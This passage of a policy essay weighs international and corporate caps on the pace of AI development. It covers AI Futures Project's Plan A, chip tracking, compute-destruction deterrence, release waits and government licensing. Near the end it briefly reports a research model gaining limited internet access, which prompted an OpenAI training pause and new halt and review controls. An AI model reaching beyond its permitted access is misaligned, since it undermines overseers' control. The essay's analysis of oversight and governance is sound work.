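The most detailed plan for an international cap is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group expects AI companies to build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and doesn't expect the leading company to slow down by itself. According to Axios's *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

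The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, describes the main steps in *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in the US, China or places that depend on them.
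2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide. AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it in both countries at the same rate.

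All AI research becomes public, so a company can't gain a lead by hiding a discovery, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to study alignment, and around 2040 they give the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons to AI that they have come to trust.

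The plan also limits industry by allowing AI-run factories only in special zones that all parties monitor. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction permits for new robots and computing power and pay the proceeds to citizens. 80,000 Hours describes the limit as one doubling of the economy a year, while the scenario's own wording, quoted in Peter McCluskey's *Plan A by AI 2040*, lets the production of robots and computing power grow fourfold a year. Both can be true because an economy can grow more slowly than its stock of robots. McCluskey puts the growth of American output in the scenario at just over 80 per cent a year from 2033.

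In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000. At that price, the government would raise $16 trillion by selling permits for all 80 million robots, or about $46,000 per American, which is close to the $45,000 dividend that McCluskey reports for that year.

A dividend of that size would give voters a reason to defend the permit system, which most rate caps don't offer, but it could also give them a reason to loosen it. If selling 50 per cent more permits lowered the price by only 20 per cent, revenue would rise by 20 per cent, and politicians could promise a larger dividend by raising the cap.

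### A capped rate and an unlimited total

A limit on yearly growth doesn't limit the total. Suppose that each of the following limits applied for eight years and that growth always reached it:

| Yearly limit | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original amount | 1.05 times | 1.15 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% growth | 1.8 times | 5.8 times | 110 times |
| One doubling | 2 times | 8 times | 256 times |
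| Fourfold growth | 4 times | 64 times | 65,536 times |

If the American robot cap of 2032 grew fourfold a year, it would pass 5 billion by 2035, or about 15 robots for every American. In AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with the limits, or roughly 70 per cent a year.

The hospital law avoids this because it is based on a fixed number of beds instead of a percentage of the existing total. A treaty could likewise allow a fixed number of new robots each year. That number would shrink as a share of the economy, though, and pressure to scrap it would grow.

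An economy growing by 80 per cent a year would nearly double between one November review and the next. Auditors could hardly tell what a single hospital reform had done while everything around it was changing so fast. Plan A might well be worth adopting because it would slow the development of superintelligence, but it would not slow society enough for people to learn from one small step before taking another.

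### Whether either side would cheat

If a rival obeys a limit that lets it grow by a factor of $g$ a year, and a cheater grows by a factor of $h$, the cheater's lead after $L$ years is

$$\left(\frac{h}{g}\right)^{L}.$$

With $g = 4$ and $h = 8$, a cheater leads by 19 per cent after three months and by a factor of four after two years. Inspectors therefore need to work quickly as well as thoroughly. Alexander uses similar arithmetic to explain why the plan limits industry as well as AI research. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years without breaking any rule about AI.

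The plan's main deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts its newest data centres where the other can reach them. *Buying Into the Singularity*, an interview with two of the plan's authors, places the American ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computers, so a government that breaks the deal keeps only what it has hidden. If it has hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips, it loses 98.5 per cent of its computing power.

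But destruction also makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose one side has hidden 3 per cent of its chips and the other 1 per cent. The difference hardly matters while the deal holds, but once both sides have destroyed every chip they can find, the side that hid more has three times as much computing power as its rival. The threat of destruction therefore works best when both sides believe that neither has hidden much.

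AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's researchers say they disagreed about this while writing it and still have "substantial uncertainty". Public research makes the problem worse because a hidden project can use every published improvement. If these improvements tripled each chip's output every year, the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would do more work after four years than the whole stock did at the start.

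The plan therefore tries to slow research on algorithms too. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to also stop researchers from sharing discoveries. The reply was that this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A Lightcone employee, whose organisation worked on the scenario, preferred to heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, which might gain 15 to 30 years. That approach seems easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but can't see ideas. But if someone found a very efficient algorithm, the remaining chips might be enough to run a dangerous system.

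China has a clear reason to sign, because it is behind and the deal would enforce parity with the United States. The United States would have to give up its lead, which American leaders accept in the scenario because repeated alarms convince them that they are losing control.

McCluskey compares the situation with the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. He thinks the arguments against an AI deal are no stronger than the arguments against that one, but he worries that a real nuclear agreement took so long. Alexander notes that such agreements also end. The American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the countries in an AI deal should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. This is a sensible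 way to plan around political instability, but it means the cap has to end whether or not researchers have solved alignment.

### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, a researcher whom McCluskey quotes, warns that a failed deal could be worse than none. The plan holds back AI capability but lets computing power grow. If computing power grew fourfold each year, there would be 1,024 times as much after five years. If the deal then collapsed, developers could use it to improve AI much faster than they would have without a deal.

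McCluskey replies that speed may not be the main source of danger, because researchers would know more about alignment by then, making even a fast race safer than one that began in 2030. It is plausible both that speed would add danger and that better alignment knowledge would reduce it. The plan would destroy the resources that would make a race fast before anyone could use them, but this has to work on the day the two governments stop cooperating. McCluskey wonders how reliable the provisions for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves would be.

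### Dividing up the permits

McCluskey expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A cap proportional to population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a robot, including whether to count surgical machines, self-driving ambulances and automatic beds.

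American politics could make this harder. McCluskey thinks Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. He also thinks 2032 is too late, because his median forecast for a large shock to employment, without regulation, is 2031. He therefore expects Americans to demand limits on robots before the treaty contains any. If Americans got those limits, their negotiators would have less to offer China in return for a Chinese cap.

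McCluskey suggests leaving robots out of the original deal and adding them a year or two later, so that a dispute about jobs doesn't delay limits on AI itself. A cap on robots would eventually be needed, though, to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the deal breaks down. He considers this a small concern at first, but it grows with the number of robots.

### Too fast for people to follow

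AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts of the scenario and then asked for the remaining objections in public. The consultant objected that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they merely think are the best they can get. In the scenario, the handover to AI comes only two years after alignment becomes a mature science, too soon for most people to understand the handover and consent to it. It also describes five centuries of progress in five years, faster than almost anyone says they want. If safety advocates call that a slowdown, anything slower may come to look politically impossible. The consultant had advised removing every date after the deal, so that the pace would depend on alignment research and on what citizens voted for.

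This is close to a revisable cap, and it seems right. A date such as 2040 is useful in a story, but a government that treated it as a deadline would have a reason to overlook bad news in 2039.

The consultant also thought the scenario exaggerated the race between the two countries. In the consultant's view, AI will cause conflict between American political parties and worry China's leaders about their control at home, so both governments may become cautious without a treaty. A treaty would also last longer if it grew out of domestic rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, sympathized with some of these criticisms. He rejected another, that the scenario assumed very fast progress uncritically, and pointed to his record of forecasting AI.

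80,000 Hours reports that the plan's authors put the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, and that Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments did adopt it. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between about 4 and 17 per cent.

### Whether adoption is slow enough already

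The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that no such cap is needed because society limits the pace by itself. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and using those products. Each step takes time, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. A hospital that adopts AI has to train staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict AI development.

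Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may spread slowly. The Chinese company Spirit AI expects a breakthrough in the software that controls humanoid robots by mid-2027 but thinks their use in homes could take at least eight years, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Founder of Chinese Startup Spirit AI Says Robot Brains Set for 2027* (2026). Critics of Plan A also dispute how quickly AI would spread through the economy, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. If AI does spread slowly, the plan's caps might rarely restrict anything, so they would do little harm.

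AI companies face few of these obstacles. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A company that uses its own model to write code doesn't need to retrain a profession or wait for a regulator. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore offers little protection against fast progress inside the companies.

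Adoption may also be slow only the first time. Suppose a ministry takes six years to install an AI system that assigns ambulances. The supplier can then update the system overnight and change how it assigns every ambulance in the country. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies well to the installation but much less to the updates. A health ministry could reasonably leave the pace of installation to its hospitals and cap how much each update may change.

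### What delay costs

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Delay would also reduce wealth. If an economy grew by 80 per cent a year, starting that growth a year late would leave people 44 per cent poorer at any later date than they would otherwise have been, although they would still be getting richer very fast.

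By a rough calculation, delaying advanced AI by a year would save more lives than it would lose if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.2 percentage points. This assumes that AI would prevent a quarter of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so that a year's delay would lead to 15 million deaths in a world of about 8 billion people. Someone who puts the chance that everyone dies at 10 per cent, and thinks a year of research would reduce it by a tenth, expects a reduction of 1 percentage point, about five times the threshold, and should accept the delay. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that the year would make no difference to it, should refuse.

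Waiting has its own dangers. Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the threats that AI might help prevent. As a delay gets longer, each extra year does less for AI safety and these other threats matter more. He thinks the risks of waiting would outweigh the safety gains after decades, not centuries.

Supporters of Plan A deny that they are asking people to give up growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander contrasts cancer cures in 2035 under the plan with disaster in 2033 without it. That comparison depends on the plan's forecasts. Alexander writes that if AI is on course for only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters either way. But if AI would have spread slowly and safely without a cap, imposing one could still delay useful treatments for no benefit.

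A delay is also more useful if people know what to do with it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that in September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei's essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with governments such as China's.

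Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead, which may explain the proposal. Companies that were behind also supported it, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though a company gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by adopting one. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so they may need government help.

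The US government was divided, at least in public. A week later, President Trump promised not to let critics destroy the industry and announced a government "AI Force", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Will Not Tolerate Attempts to Slow AI Growth* (2026). Yet Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that AI risk was at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi Jinping that month. The White House then took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would not itself limit the pace of AI, but two governments that wanted to enforce a cap would need one.

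Amodei suggested that the two countries might eventually agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because AI would keep improving under a speed limit, so inspectors would face more capable systems every year, whereas a capped stock of missiles stays the same size.

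OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs one review before staff can use it outside research and another before its public release. The first review matters because a limit on releases alone would leave a company free to use a powerful model internally.

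Companies also release models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The first group had time to fix weaknesses before most attackers had comparable tools. Staged release is a small step that produces information, but it is only partly reversible, because nobody can take back what the first users learned.

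In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with five parts, including a speed limit on AI self-improvement. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. As Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

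### Government control of releases

The US government can already stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement and sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

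These episodes show that a government can enforce a limit on companies in its own territory within days, but not that it would enforce a rate cap. Officials dealt with particular models, and no law set in advance how much change a company could make in a year. A government could use the same powers to protect the public, favour one company or help its country win a race. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems assume a regulator that wants what society wants, and these powers don't ensure that a regulator will.

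### How long the waits are

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. The various waits compare with that interval as follows:

| Wait | Days | Share of the 153 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 | 7% |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait before self-improvement | 14 | 9% |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June | 19 | 12% |
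| Early access for the US government | up to 30 | up to 20% |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | at least 42 | at least 27% |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for the law | 60–90 | 39–59% |

If a wait simply added 14 days to the 153 between models, Anthropic would produce about 8 per cent fewer models over time. With a 90-day wait, it would produce 37 per cent fewer. The real effect would be smaller because staff could use the wait to prepare data or build the next data centre.

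A fixed wait between generations of models has a larger effect as development gets faster. If AI could produce a new generation in 30 days, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations by about a third, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by three quarters. However fast development became, a wait of $w$ days would allow at most $365/w$ generations a year, which is 26 with a 14-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. A regulator could check compliance simply by comparing dates. But the wait limits only the number of generations, so a company allowed four a year has a strong incentive to make each advance as large as it can.

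None of these waits is long enough to judge how a model affects a hospital. A 30-day test might reveal that a planner can write computer viruses, but not that its ambulance routes fail in the snow. If the supplier released a new version every 153 days, it would replace the planner about twice between November reviews. If the ministry wanted to keep one version for several cycles, it could require that in its contract without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act.
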